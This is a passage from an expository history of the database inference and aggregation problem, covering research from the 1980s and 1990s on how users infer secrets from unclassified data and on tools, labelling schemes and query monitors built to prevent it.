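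Morgenstern used the measure in 1987 to define a sphere of influence, which is everything that a user can infer from a given core of data. In Chen's account, the administrator picks a threshold, and an item belongs to the sphere if its INFER value from some item in the core is above that threshold. A system is safe if, for every level, the sphere around the data at or below that level contains nothing that users at that level are not allowed to see. Morgenstern's method could work forwards from data at low levels to find what could be inferred from it, or backwards from a secret to find the data that revealed it.

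Chen points out that these inferences, unlike those of Goguen and Meseguer, can't be reliably chained. A person's street may reveal something about who they are, and knowing who works on a project may reveal something about the project, but the street reveals much less about the project. A program that joins such steps can therefore report channels too weak to matter.

A threshold can also miss facts that reveal too much only when combined. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and Lee's building and Lee's training each leave four possible projects. Each fact scores 0.33, which is below the threshold, but if only two projects fit both facts, the pair scores 0.67. Chen's version of the definition tests facts one at a time, so it would classify the database as safe. Testing the facts singly and in every combination would take 1,048,575 checks for just 20 facts.

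By 1991 Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of the research institute SRI had a partial answer to the objection about effort. They distinguished deductive channels, in which high data follow strictly from low data, from abductive ones, in which they would follow if the user also knew certain other low facts. Ulam's letter opened an abductive channel because an astronomer was likely to know the missing fact, the visibility of Canopus. A third type, the probabilistic channel, makes a secret more likely to be true without proving it. Burns records that at the 1991 workshop Garvey proposed giving a cost to each assumption and each step of reasoning. If the total was high enough, the administrator could regard the secret as reasonably safe. This would deal with the encrypted message, but somebody would still have to choose the costs.

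### Looking for a second path

Thomas Hinke, then at the company TRW, took a more practical approach in 1988. He drew the database as a graph, with a point for each type of thing and a line for each relationship, and then checked whether users could get around a secret relationship by another route. Chen describes an example from a research laboratory that wants to hide which companies support a sensitive project:

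| Link | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Project – Company | Cleared users only |
| Project – Meeting | Everyone |
| Meeting – Person attending | Cleared users only |
| Meeting – Contact who booked the room | Everyone |
| Contact – Person visiting | Everyone |
| Person – Employer | Everyone |

The test ignores the two secret links and searches for another route from Project to Company. The most direct one goes from the project to a meeting, then to the people who attended it and their employers, but the laboratory has already blocked it by hiding who attends each meeting. A longer route is still open. A user can look up a meeting about project X-1, find the contact who booked the room, find a visitor with the same contact, and see that the visitor works for company XYZ. The user can then infer that XYZ probably supports X-1.

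The user in this example assumes that a visitor who shares a contact with a meeting is attending it, and that a company whose employee attends is supporting the project. Hinke's search looks only for an unbroken route through the graph, so it needs neither assumption. This makes the search simple, and it always finishes because the graph is finite. This approach also let Hinke include common knowledge in the field as well as facts from the database.

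However, the search produces many false alarms. If the same contact hosts two meetings, the visitor may be attending the other one. If the graph also links people to the companies they bank with, the search will find a route from the project to somebody's bank. Splitting "Company" into defence contractors and banks removes this route, but the designer then has to draw separate links for insurers, shops, factories and so on. Hinke's alternative was for experts to review the routes and add rules to filter out the false ones.

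Chen writes that the method never misses an inference path, but this is true only of paths whose links somebody has drawn. Ashby and colleagues note that it detects only simple inferences that run from one link to the next. Removing a real path once the search finds it can also be inconvenient. In the example, the contact also escorts visitors around the building, so the laboratory would struggle to hide the contact's name from everyone at the front desk.

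### Raising the labels

If low data reveal a secret, the obvious fix is to raise the label on some of those data. In 1988 Catherine Meadows and Sushil Jajodia formulated a general rule for this, the Basic Security Principle, which requires an item's label to be at least as high as the label on any data that affect it. Otherwise information can flow from the high data to people who are cleared to see only the low item.

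Ashby's cargo movements violate this principle. A classified plan determines where each load goes, so each movement should be classified at least as high as the plan. But then the dock workers and drivers who handle the cargo would need clearances. An organization could avoid every inference problem by giving all its data a high classification and clearing all its staff, as Ashby and colleagues point out, but people would then have access to information they shouldn't see.

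They also mention two practical problems with the principle. The number of possible inferences can be very large, and nobody can anticipate all of them. Some data are already public, or must be by law, so the administrator cannot raise their labels.

Users can also learn from the way a system applies its labels. At the 1991 workshop, Rae Burns of MITRE suggested that the system should reject or upgrade an entry if a user with low clearance typed in something that should be classified high. But a clerk who watches entries disappear can work out the rule, for example that all flights to Baghdad are top secret. B. J. Sowerbutts and S. Cordingley had already distinguished static inference, which draws on facts the user is allowed to see, from dynamic inference, in which the user also learns from how the database responds to operations, as the clerk does.

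Even for a small and well-defined class of inferences, choosing which labels to raise is hard. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, studied inferences from regularities in a table, such as functional dependencies, in which the value in one column determines the value in another. If rank determines salary, a user who can see everyone's rank and knows one person's salary also knows the salary of everyone else at that rank.

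The other type, the multivalued dependency, lets a user infer whole rows. Suppose every engineer on a project deals with all its suppliers. If a user sees that Lee deals with Acme and that Kim, on the same project, deals with Bolt, the user can infer that Lee also deals with Bolt and Kim with Acme, even if those rows are secret.

To stop an inference from a functional dependency, the administrator must raise the label on at least one of the columns that determine the secret. Suppose salary is secret and any of three pairs of columns determines it: rank and division, rank and years of service, or division and parking zone. Raising rank blocks the first two pairs but leaves the third. To block all three, the administrator can raise rank and either division or parking zone, and most users would miss parking zone less than division. Once rank is secret, the administrator must also raise any low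 column that determines rank, such as job title.

An administrator can easily find a safe set of labels by raising all of them. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that finding the safe set that loses the least information is NP-complete, like finding the most informative set of safe answers in query auditing. The proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to choose the fewest items that include at least one from each of several groups. A program that tried every combination would have to check about a billion for 30 columns, and each additional column would double that number. Su and Ozsoyoglu nevertheless gave an exact algorithm.

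### What Thuraisingham proved undecidable

In June 1990, at a workshop in Franconia, New Hampshire, Bhavani Thuraisingham presented a stronger result than NP-completeness. According to Sandhu (1991), in *Report on the Computer Security Foundations Workshop III*, she used recursion theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can and can't calculate in principle, to show that deciding whether a database is insecure is undecidable. This means that no program can take any database, with whatever rules of inference apply to it, and always give the right answer after a finite time. Large NP-complete problems take too long to solve, but a computer can always solve them given enough time.

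Rules of inference can be rich enough to describe the steps of any computer program. Someone could therefore construct a database in which a secret follows from low data if, and only if, a particular program eventually stops. A perfect security checker could then determine whether any given program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Sandhu remarked that the result was "no surprise" and could be demonstrated in any number of ways. Goguen and Meseguer's comment about semidecidability had already hinted at it. Sandhu saw merit in the recursion theory because it naturally related the inference problem to degrees of unsolvability, which rank undecidable problems by how much solving one would help solve another.

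The result rules out a single checker for all databases, but a checker can still work for a particular database, or for every database with sufficiently simple rules. Hinke's search is one example. Thuraisingham later wrote that researchers developed approaches to particular types of inference after she had shown the general problem to be unsolvable, but some of this work came before her proof. Hinke's paper dates from 1988, and T. Su proved a version of the NP-completeness result in a 1986 dissertation.

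### The closed-world assumption

Most of these methods depend on the closed-world assumption, which Denning and many others adopted. It supposes that users know only what the database holds, so that both the secret and all the facts leading to it are in the database. (In logic programming, the same phrase means that anything not on record is false.)

Ashby and colleagues list eleven kinds of information that people use to make inferences, and the assumption covers seven of them. The seven include the stored data, the names of tables and columns, statistics, and the fact that an entry is missing or has just changed. The assumption leaves out common knowledge, common sense, expertise in the field, and whatever people in an organization know about their data but haven't written down. In the XYZ example, the organization's telephone number led to its staff and their degrees in Russian. Every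 step was in the database, so a program could have found the channel. It would have missed the inference in Ulam's letter, which depends on the latitudes at which Canopus is visible, because no personnel database lists them.

Researchers knew that the assumption was false. Garvey told the 1991 workshop that users reason partly from low facts they know but the database doesn't contain, and that any practical approach would have to allow for this. But without some limit on outside knowledge, nobody could list the contents of KNOWN, calculate *H*(*y* given *x*) or finish drawing Hinke's graph. Ashby and colleagues accept that a general solution is impossible because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning, and they conclude that even partial solutions require limiting the problem. A program that works within the limit can still find real inference channels. If it finds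 none, that shows only that the secret can't be inferred from the database alone.

Thuraisingham's 1987 design also covered some knowledge from outside the database by letting administrators add facts about the world to the system's rules. One sample rule made employees' names secret if Reagan was president. The program could reason only from outside facts that someone had entered. In 1994 Donald Marks found a limited guarantee that holds regardless of what users know from elsewhere, as long as the secret and the data they start from are both in the database.

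## Aggregation, 1986–1996: when only the collection is secret

Hinke's search and similar methods looked for a chain of facts with low classifications that led to a secret, which doesn't help when the secret is a whole telephone directory. In 1987 Dorothy Denning and six colleagues distinguished two versions of the aggregation problem. In data association, the secret is the link between different items, such as a name and a salary, while in cardinal aggregation it is a collection of many items of the same kind. Ashby and colleagues concluded in 1996 that designers could already protect secret links by arranging their tables carefully, but that nobody had an effective way to limit how many items a user could collect.

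### Storing the link separately

Suppose a company lets everyone see a list of its employees and a list of the salaries it pays, but keeps secret who earns what. Denning in 1986 and Teresa Lunt of SRI in 1989 proposed storing the link in a table of its own and giving only that table a high label. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel use this design in a paper in Burns's workshop volume:

| Table | Columns | Label |
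|---|---|---|
| Employees | Employee number, name, address | Unclassified |
| Salaries | Salary number, salary | Unclassified |
| Link | Employee number, salary number | Secret |

An uncleared user can count the staff or work out the average salary, but can't match a salary to a name. A payroll officer with a Secret clearance can match them by combining the three tables. The system labels the result Secret because it gives any result the highest label among the data that went into it.

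The same design works for links between two kinds of thing. Ashby and colleagues describe a fictional technology company whose less-cleared staff may know its projects and its clients, but not which client pays for which project. In an ordinary database, the designer would put the client's number in the project table. Here the designer puts it in a separate table that links projects to clients and is labeled high. If the database doesn't support labels, the designer can still restrict the link table to named users, but any of them can copy the data and pass it on.

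Lunt's 1989 paper, *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies*, also tightened the definition of aggregation. T. Y. Lin quotes two conditions from it in a paper in Lunt's collection *Research Directions in Database Security, II* (1990). The collection of facts must be classified strictly higher than the individual facts in it, and strictly higher than every smaller collection of those facts.

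The condition on smaller collections helps a designer identify what to protect. A list of 500 employees with their salaries is Secret, but so is every line of it, so the list is not an aggregate in Lunt's sense. The aggregate is a single name with a single salary. Restricting access only to the whole list would not protect the secret, because one line already reveals it. The designer can instead put an ordinary label on the link between name and salary.

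### When users can rebuild the link

The remedy works only if users have no other way to match the two lists. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel show how easily a designer can break this condition. Suppose the company wants to record each employee's start date, which isn't secret, and adds it to the salary table. Colleagues usually know when somebody started. If they know Ann joined on 3 May and only one row has that date, they can find her salary.

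They generalize from this case, warning that a user may be able to find the link if a name leads to only a few employee numbers and a start date to only a few salary numbers. If Ann is one of ten people who started on 3 May and all ten earn $52,000, the user learns her salary without knowing which row is hers.

The designer can fix this by moving the start date to the employee table, or to a separate table with the employee number. If the separate table had the salary number instead, the leak would remain. Garvey and colleagues call a column like the start date an "almost key", because it nearly identifies a person. A program can find columns with many different values, but it can't determine from the tables alone which of those values an employee's coworkers are likely to know.

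The order of the rows can also reveal the link. Lunt warned that a user could match employees to their salaries if the system sorted both tables the same way. The obvious precaution is to shuffle one of the tables, but timing may still reveal the link. If a new employee and a new salary both appear on Monday, a user who saved copies of the tables on Friday can match them.

Yazun Al-Eifan and Lin tried to measure how well a list had been shuffled. They scored arrangements of five items, and the score fell from 2.025 for the original order to zero for the order 4, 5, 1, 2, 3. They thought the measure captured the intuitive idea of randomness. But an attacker could easily undo the arrangement that scored zero, because it only moves the last two items to the front, and a list of five has only five rotations to try.

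These leaks are inference channels, so Denning and Lunt's remedy turns the aggregation problem into the inference problem from the previous section. This is still progress, because the designer now has a specific secret to protect and can look for ways to infer it.

### More than five records

Victoria Ashby studied the guides that tell officials how to classify information and found a different kind of rule. According to Burns, the guides for some Army systems classified any collection of more than five records as Secret but left smaller collections unclassified. Any sum or average over more than five records was also Secret.

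Participants at the 1991 workshop discussed several ways to enforce this. The system could refuse to calculate sums and averages for low users, or limit each calculation to five records. It could accept only queries written and checked in advance. Bill Maimone of Oracle suggested auditing low users and raising an alarm if they asked for too many records. Most of these measures limit only a single query, so a user could get five records in the morning and five more in the afternoon.

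Some participants objected that the guides had misidentified the secret. In their view, the Army wanted to protect whatever a reader could infer from the records, and the number five was only a stand-in for that. The comparison with statistical databases supports them. A hospital withholds totals for small groups, which could expose a patient, and releases them for large ones, whereas the Army's rule did the reverse. Whether a large total is safer than a small one depends on what it might reveal, which the rule didn't specify.

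Ashby and colleagues discuss an Army troop list with the same difficulty. Anyone may read the entry for a single organization, including one with a secret mission, but the complete list is classified. They report that it is hard to get anybody to decide how many organizations a user may combine before the result becomes classified. If the secret is the Army's fighting strength, a list of the combat units alone would disclose it, while a much longer list of civilian-based organizations might reveal little. A reader might also be able to estimate fighting strength from the communications units.

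Counting works no better for network outages. Suppose three circuits connect a base to the rest of a network. If two are down, an attacker can learn from a list of just those two which circuit to cut. A list of fifty outages in places with plenty of spare circuits could be far less useful to the attacker. A rule that allowed lists of at most five outages would release the dangerous list and block the less useful one.

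Even when an organization has stated its secret, it may not be able to say how many records together would reveal it. Ashby and colleagues describe a fictional company that wants to hide which critical technologies it works on. Each employee's degree is unclassified, but the full list of degrees is classified because it could reveal the company's specialties. They ask where the limit should be, and suggest ten employees, ten percent of employees, everyone on a particular project or, jokingly, "all employees with blue eyes". The choice of employees matters as well as the number, since the degrees of six people on one secret project may reveal more than those of 200 people spread across the company.

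A fixed limit also implies that whichever record crosses it does all the damage. Quist's puzzle about the 500 missile silos shows the same weakness. Agencies could defend a limit if they knew which inference the limit prevented and roughly how many records that inference required, but in these cases nobody had worked that out.

Lunt's conditions show why the link remedy doesn't help here. Under the five-record rule, the smallest secret collections are groups of six. Twenty records contain 38,760 different groups of six, and each record belongs to 11,628 of them. A designer can store the links between 500 names and 500 salaries in one table and label that table high, but there is no such table here because no particular relationship between the records is secret.

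### Meadows's objection and the case for a limit

Ashby and colleagues cite a 1991 work by Catherine Meadows for the view that policies of this kind are fundamentally unsound. They are not surprised that researchers have failed to find effective mechanisms for a policy that some of those researchers consider unsound.

Ashby and colleagues trace most cardinal aggregation policies to the conflict between secrecy and dealing with outsiders. An organization has to protect its information, but it also has to give its staff what they need, keep its costs down, and deal efficiently with outsiders who have no clearances. An agency can't expect a supplier to get a clearance before calling the purchasing office, and a network operator can't treat every broken circuit as a secret, so such organizations classify only the collection.

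This explains well why the policies exist, but it doesn't answer Meadows, or Quist's argument that an adversary can assemble the collection from its public parts. Locking up the official copy may still help, because a stolen directory gives a spy everything at once, while someone requesting 6,000 numbers one by one needs time and may attract attention. Ashby and colleagues point out that the rule also creates a new vulnerability, because users may be able to assemble the collection without anyone noticing.

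When only the collection is secret, one way to protect it is to store everything at the high classification level and release single items on request. A reviewer sees each request and can judge how much a person is asking for and why. This is like calling an organization's operator, who can check that the caller at least knows an employee's name and workplace. The CIA's operator did much the same in 1975, when certain employees' numbers were not available by telephone. Reviewing each request suits a telephone directory, but it becomes unworkable if thousands of people need items every day.

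### Three blocks out of ten

For larger databases, Lunt suggested dividing the records into separate tables and giving each user access to only some of the tables. Ashby and colleagues illustrate this with a database of 1,000 records in which any collection of more than 300 records is secret. The administrator divides the records into ten blocks of 100 and lets each user read only three, so no single user can read more than 300 records.

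However, two users with no blocks in common have 600 records between them, which is twice the limit, and four users can cover the whole database. Even two users who share two of their three blocks have 400 records. Two users who pool their records stay within the limit only if they have the same three blocks. There are 120 ways to choose three blocks out of ten, so if the administrator assigns blocks at random, the chance of this is one in 120. The administrator can prevent the problem by giving every uncleared user the same three blocks, but then none of them can read the other 700 records.

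The division also obstructs people who don't want the whole collection. A user who needs one particular record has a 30% chance of being able to read it. If a job requires four records from four different blocks, no user can do it, even though four is far fewer than 300. The administrator also has to keep adjusting the blocks. If each block grows by 10%, three blocks contain 330 records and every user is over the limit.

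In 1988 J. Wilson proposed a method based on views, which are queries that an administrator writes in advance. The administrator gives a low label to a view that returns a few records and a high label to one that returns a large part of the collection. The system labels the answers to users' own queries high, and somebody has to review them before an uncleared user can see them. This ensures that large collections get the correct label when cleared users ask for them. But an uncleared user can build up a collection from many small answers, and a high label on an apparently harmless query may suggest that a secret exists. To stop gradual collection, the system would have to keep count of what each user has seen, as Motro and colleagues proposed in 1994.

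### Choosing which items to hide

Lin developed a more mathematical treatment for cases in which the data's owner can list the secret collections in advance. His paper in Lunt's collection compares two labels for the same data. The system calculates one by taking the highest label among the items, and officials assign the other according to what the data mean in the real world. For example, the name Smith and the number 500,000 are both Unclassified, so the calculated label for the pair is also Unclassified. But if 500,000 is Smith's salary, officials may classify the pair as Secret, and the mismatch shows an aggregation problem.

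The labels can also differ in the other direction. In another of Lin's examples, the numbers of US troops in five European cities have labels from Confidential to Top Secret, so the calculated label for their total, 2,331, is Top Secret. Officials may still declassify the total for a news release. If they later release the combined figure for four of the cities, 1,831, anyone can subtract it from the total to find that the fifth city has 500 troops.

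Lin calls a collection a simple aggregate if it is secret but every smaller part of it is harmless. Hiding any one item is then enough to protect the secret. When several aggregates overlap, the owner can hide fewer items by choosing ones that belong to more than one aggregate. Ashby and colleagues illustrate the method with ten lettered items that form four secret collections: ABC, ACF, DFYZ and EFGH.

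No single item belongs to all four, so the owner has to hide at least two. F belongs to every collection except ABC, and hiding A, B or C as well takes care of that one. The smallest solutions are therefore A and F, B and F, or C and F, each of which leaves eight of the ten items available. Ashby and colleagues name A and F and C and F, but overlook B and F. The table shows which hidden items break each collection:

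| Hidden items | ABC | ACF | DFYZ | EFGH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | A | A, F | F | F |
| B and F | B | F | F | F |
| C and F | C | C, F | F | F |
| A, D and E | A | A | D | E |

The last row is for an owner who can't hide F, perhaps because everybody needs it. That owner has to hide three items: either A or C; one of D, Y and Z; and one of E, G and H. This gives 18 possible combinations. Ashby and colleagues note that the owner has to decide whether it matters more to keep as many items as possible available or to keep particular ones available.

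This is the hitting set problem that Su and Ozsoyoglu used in their proof about labels, so finding the smallest solution can take far too long when there are many overlapping collections. Hiding items also fails if users can learn a hidden item elsewhere. If the owner hides A and F and a user learns F from a newspaper, that user can complete both DFYZ and EFGH.

Lin's method was meant for data association, and when it is applied to quantities, the owner may have to hide most of the records. To break every group of six among 20 records, the owner has to hide 15. In the database of 1,000 records with a limit of 300, the owner has to hide 700, the same number as when every user gets the same three blocks.

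A secret collection can also contain smaller secret collections. Lin considers six Unclassified items of which the first two together are Confidential, the first four are Secret, and all six are Top Secret. His procedure replaces the pair with one Confidential item, then the group of four with one Secret item, and then all six with one Top Secret item. A security officer or a special program then has to approve the release of any of the six original items, though each is harmless on its own. Lin admitted that this might not be very satisfactory. In later work he raised the label on just one item and gave uncleared users a cover story in its place.

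### The Chinese Wall

Researchers sometimes described the Chinese Wall policy as an aggregation policy because it also restricts what one person may combine. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a practice of financial firms. A market analyst who has inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitors, but may advise companies in other industries.

Sandhu illustrates the rule in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* with two banks, A and B, and two oil companies, X and Y. A new consultant may open any of the four companies' files. After opening bank A's file, the consultant can no longer open bank B's but can still open either oil company's. If the consultant then opens company X's file, they can no longer open company Y's. The consultant can therefore see the files of at most one company in each group of competitors.

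Ashby and colleagues explain why this isn't aggregation. The files of banks A and B are each confidential already, and combining them doesn't make them more secret. The rule exists because a person who has read both would have a conflict of interest. They compare the rule to a clearance for exactly one compartment, which the user chooses by opening a file in it.

The Chinese Wall is a stateful rule, because the system has to store what the consultant has read. Brewer and Nash argued that the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard formal model of labels and clearances, could not represent it correctly. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, disagreed and showed how an ordered system of labels could enforce it. Both versions need to store only one choice for each group of competitors, which is much easier than tracking every record a user has seen.

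The rule also has a more modest aim than a limit on quantity. Sandhu describes its purpose as preventing conflicts of interest for individual consultants, so a firm may assign bank A to one consultant and bank B to another. The two must not exchange what they know, but the firm wants the work divided this way. In the database with ten blocks, by contrast, an attacker needs only two users with different blocks.

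### Government practice

The US government briefly tried to extend controls on collections to unclassified information. In October 1986 John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, signed a policy on "sensitive, but unclassified" information in federal computer systems. It covered information whose disclosure could harm national security or many other government interests, including economic and technological ones. Officials had also visited companies that sold access to databases, including Mead Data Central, the owner of Nexis, to discuss restricting how the databases were used. They worried that foreign governments could assemble valuable intelligence from large amounts of open technical literature.

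Librarians, database companies and members of Congress objected, and Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987. Restrictions would have been hard to enforce anyway. The companies' customers had no clearances, the articles had no secrecy labels, and libraries held much of the same material. A foreign government could also have had somebody else subscribe. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which, as Ashby and colleagues note, required protection for sensitive unclassified information such as personnel and financial records. The act applied to federal computer systems and did not restrict what the public could look up in commercial databases.

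The rule for classifying compilations in section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 is closer to data association than to a numerical limit, because the compilation has to reveal an additional association or relationship. A table that links contractors to the secret agencies they work for could easily meet this requirement. The troop list could meet it if an official explained what the list showed about the Army's fighting strength. A rule stating only that six records together are Secret would not be enough, because the official would still have to identify the relationship they reveal.

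A U.S. Army (2025) memorandum takes a similar approach to the Army's modern data systems. It uses "aggregation" to mean associating data and provides a framework for assessing how sensitive the result is when staff join two or more data products, release a new one or build a new system. Staff can plan a review around these events, but a person who copies a directory one entry at a time may not trigger any of them.

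## Tools and query monitors, 1988–1998, and the official verdict

From the late 1980s, researchers built programs to find or close inference channels. Some checked the design of a database before anyone used it. Others monitored users' queries, so they could account for what users had already seen, but this added work to every query. Ashby and colleagues reviewed these projects in their 1996 report.

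*Inference and Cover Stories* gives an example of what the programs had to find. A database keeps the true purpose of a flight secret, but any user can look up the flight's pilot, the pilot's organization, and the type of mission that organization flies. A user who looks up all three can work out that the flight is a reconnaissance mission.

### Checking the design

Papers from a conference in Vancouver described two design tools (International Federation for Information Processing [IFIP], 1992). One was SRI's DISSECT, a prototype that read the definitions of the tables and their labels but not the data in them. At a 1994 workshop, Thomas Garvey of SRI explained that this avoided a computationally intensive analysis of the data at every query (Notargiacomo, 1995, *Research Directions in Database Security VI*).

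DISSECT mainly followed foreign keys, columns that point to a row in another table. The flight table, for example, has a column for the pilot's number, which points to that pilot's row in the pilot table. If both a secret key and a chain of low keys connected two tables, DISSECT reported a possible inference channel. In the flight example, it would report the chain from flight to pilot to organization to mission.

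DISSECT could not determine whether a chain revealed the same fact as the secret link. Suppose a flight's destination is secret, but users can look up the pilot and the pilot's home airport. The secret link and this chain both connect a flight to an airport, so DISSECT would report them, even though pilots usually fly to other airports too. The designer had to review each report and could ignore it.

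If the designer wanted to close a channel, DISSECT could choose which labels to raise. The designer first gave each column a cost for hiding it. Suppose users can also trace a flight to an organization through its aircraft, and the costs are as follows:

| Link to hide | Cost |
|---|---|
| Flight – Pilot | 9 |
| Pilot – Organization | 2 |
| Flight – Aircraft | 6 |
| Aircraft – Organization | 3 |
| Organization – Mission | 4 |

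If the only route ran through the pilot, the lowest-cost repair would be to hide each pilot's organization, at a cost of 2. Because there are two routes, the designer would also have to hide each aircraft's organization, bringing the cost to 5. Hiding each organization's mission type instead closes both routes at a cost of 4. Leonard Binns of the US Defense Department warned that raising a label could open what looked like new channels. Here, each organization's mission type is now secret too, so the designer has to check whether users can infer it from something else.

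DISSECT also looked for columns that users could match even though the designer had never meant to connect them. For example, a user could search for the same number in the home and office telephone columns and find somebody who works from home. The designer had to specify which columns held the same type of data. Binns's method treated columns as related if they had the same name, and Garvey criticized it for producing false alarms and missing related columns with different names.

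The other tool came from the AERIE project at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, where Hinke now worked. The administrator named the facts to protect, and AERIE searched for ways to infer them. It represented the tables, the data and expert knowledge of the field as graphs, much as Hinke had done in 1988.

The project's detection program, Merlin, looked for second paths using functional dependencies. Roughly, it started with the flight number, added the columns that the flight number determines, then the columns that those determine, and checked whether the mission type was among them. Ashby and colleagues report that Merlin missed some real inferences. One likely reason is that a functional dependency exists only if each value in one column corresponds to a single value in the other. If an organization flies two types of mission, the organization does not determine the mission type,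 but a user who knows the organization still has a good chance of guessing it.

The Alabama team also wrote a program called Genie to generate test databases. Each database was meant to describe events in a small imaginary world and contain inferences for detection tools to find. Ashby and colleagues give no detection rates for Merlin or DISSECT, so it is unclear how much either tool missed.

Donald Marks of the National Security Agency criticized both approaches at the 1994 workshop. He accepted that SRI's method was fast enough to use, but said it missed many rules of inference, especially subtle ones. The Alabama method could include more kinds of rules because experts supplied them, but nobody could tell when the experts had found every rule.

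### Monitoring queries

MITRE turned Thuraisingham's 1987 design into a working prototype by adding a "constraint processor" to Allbase, a Hewlett-Packard database product. The processor changed a user's query before the database answered it. For example, if the destinations of flights carrying weapons were secret and an uncleared user asked for all destinations, the processor could add a condition excluding those flights. It could also remove items from the answer, based on what the database had already released and any facts about the outside world that an administrator had entered.

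This checking took time, so MITRE did some of it earlier. A second processor applied the simpler rules when somebody entered or changed data, and gave each entry the right label. A separate tool suggested minimum labels for the columns while a designer was planning the database.

Ford Aerospace planned a program that would calculate the probability of each inference and advise a security officer on which labels to change, but the project got only as far as an outline design. Binns proposed a more modest check for channels that a designer had found but could not practically close. Whenever a table on one of the routes changed, the system would check whether the new data had opened the channel and, if so, alert the security officer. The check needed access to both the secret and the low route, so it had to run with a high clearance or as a trusted program.

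LOCK Data Views made more use of past queries, so it resembles the later stateful safeguards for language models. It was a database for LOCK, a secure computer whose developers were aiming for the highest US government security rating. It recorded in history files what it had opened to answer queries from users with low clearances. Once those users had seen enough to deduce a secret, it raised the security label on the answer, on the file they were asking for, or on the process running the query.

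The system also used the same history to help enforce limits on collections. An administrator could write a rule that labelled a large answer Secret while leaving each record in it Unclassified. Each time the system assembled an answer, it consulted the history and applied the rule before the user saw the answer. In principle, this could stop a user who collected the records a few at a time.

Ashby and colleagues thought that auditing of this kind might deter attackers, who would know that the system could discover them, but that it might be too cumbersome for practical use. It did not deal with pooling, and it could detect only a narrow range of inferences because it relied on an attack showing up in the records as abnormal behaviour. Somebody also had to decide how long to keep the history. If the system deleted it after a year, a user could wait a year and start again, and if it never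 deleted anything, the files would keep growing.

### Cover stories

Withholding a fact can draw attention to it. If every flight except one has a cargo listed, a curious user will wonder about the exception. The database can instead give users with low clearance a cover story, such as listing food when the cargo is weapons. It can also give them a vaguer but true answer, such as "equipment" when the cargo is electronic equipment.

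Storing a cover story requires two records for the same flight, which ordinary databases don't allow. In 1987, Denning and six colleagues had proposed polyinstantiation to solve a related problem. Suppose an uncleared clerk tries to add flight 12 when a secret flight 12 already exists. If the system refuses, the clerk learns about the secret flight, and if it replaces the old record, the secret data are lost. Polyinstantiation keeps both records and distinguishes them by their labels. An administrator can use the same arrangement to show uncleared users a flight carrying medical supplies and cleared users the reconnaissance mission.

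A cover story can fail if users find the truth elsewhere. In the flight example, they can ignore the medical supplies and follow the pilot to the organization and its missions. In *Inference and Cover Stories*, Binns suggested adding a second cover story in one of those three tables or redesigning the database. A second false entry could mislead someone who needs the real one. For instance, an uncleared scheduler who relied on a false name for the pilot could call the wrong person.

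A cover story can also give away the secret itself, as happened with organization XYZ, whose record hid its Russian specialty but included its real telephone number. Binns explained that designers include real details because a user who dials a false number may start to doubt the rest of the record and look for the answer another way. His test searched the cover story's table for any column that began a low route to the hidden fact, but it did not check whether the same details helped users infer some other secret.

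Binns's test would not detect a weakness in his sample classification guide. The guide makes four specialties Confidential and replaces them with the broader terms "Language" and "Engineering". Of the four, Russian and metalinguistics naturally fall under "Language". The database can list all other specialties by name because they are unclassified. A user who sees "Spanish" in one organization's record and only "Language" in another's may suspect that the second is hiding its specialty. If the user has also read the guide, they can narrow it down to Russian or metalinguistics.

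SRI's researchers hoped that programs would eventually generate cover stories automatically. Ravi Sandhu was more cautious at the 1994 workshop, and warned that duplicate records could cause confusion if administrators didn't manage them properly.

### Counting distinct records

In 1994, Motro and colleagues returned to collections that are secret only because of their size. Their system tracks the records each user has already seen. Ashby and colleagues write that the difficulty of this task had previously "seemed insurmountable".

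An administrator first defines a sensitive concept, which is a description of some of the records, such as "employees in Building 1". The administrator then sets a threshold for how many of those records any one user may see. If the threshold is ten, the account for one user might develop like this:

| Query | Building 1 records in the answer | New to this user | Total if released | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
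| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Answer |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | Answer |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | Answer |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 11 | Refuse |

A system that added up the number of people in each answer would have reached 11 at the second query and refused it, although the two answers covered only eight different people. Motro and colleagues' system tracks which records it has released, so users can look up the same colleague repeatedly without using up their allowance.

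The system also detects queries that avoid the administrator's wording. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a user could ask about Division A without mentioning the building. The system would detect that the two descriptions cover related data and count the records anyway. Motro and colleagues said that their method also stopped users from splitting a query into smaller, less conspicuous ones, and that the accounting was accurate and efficient.

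The claim about economy is plausible, at least for storage. The simplest account needs only one yes-or-no mark for each pair of user and record. For 1,000 users and a directory of 6,000 entries, that is 6 million marks, or about 750 kilobytes.

The restrictions on queries are more serious. The method works only for a database with a single table, and a query can only choose columns and set conditions of the form "building = 1", joined with "and". The method excludes "salary above $50,000" and "Building 1 or Building 2", as well as any query that combines two tables, such as the one that exposed the reconnaissance flight. Motro and colleagues expected they could remove these limits but had not yet done so.

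The administrator still has to choose the threshold, which agencies had found so hard with troop lists and telephone books. Honest users can also reach the threshold over time. If users may see 300 directory entries, an employee who needs two new numbers a week will reach the limit in just under three years. The administrator could let old entries expire from the account, but then a patient user could copy the whole directory. Each user also has a separate account, so two users who pool their answers can get twice as much.

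### Patterns in the data

Most of the design tools used only the general rules of a database. In 1998, Raymond Yip and Karl Levitt of the University of California, Davis, published a detection system that also used patterns in the data. The project's overview, *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, gives the example of job titles and salaries. Vice-presidents may earn different amounts, so a job title does not determine a salary in general, and a tool that checks only the design will find no dependency. But if all the junior clerks happen to earn the same amount, their job title does determine their salary.

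The Davis system audited users' queries for five types of inference. It looked for logical implications, unique characteristics, overlapping answers, complementary answers, and dependencies like the one for clerks. Overlapping answers can reveal a salary even if the database never shows names and salaries together. Suppose the salaries in the accounts department are $41,000, $48,000 and $55,000, and the salaries of employees over 60 are $48,000 and $63,000. A user who knows that Ann is the only person over 60 in accounts can conclude that she earns $48,000.

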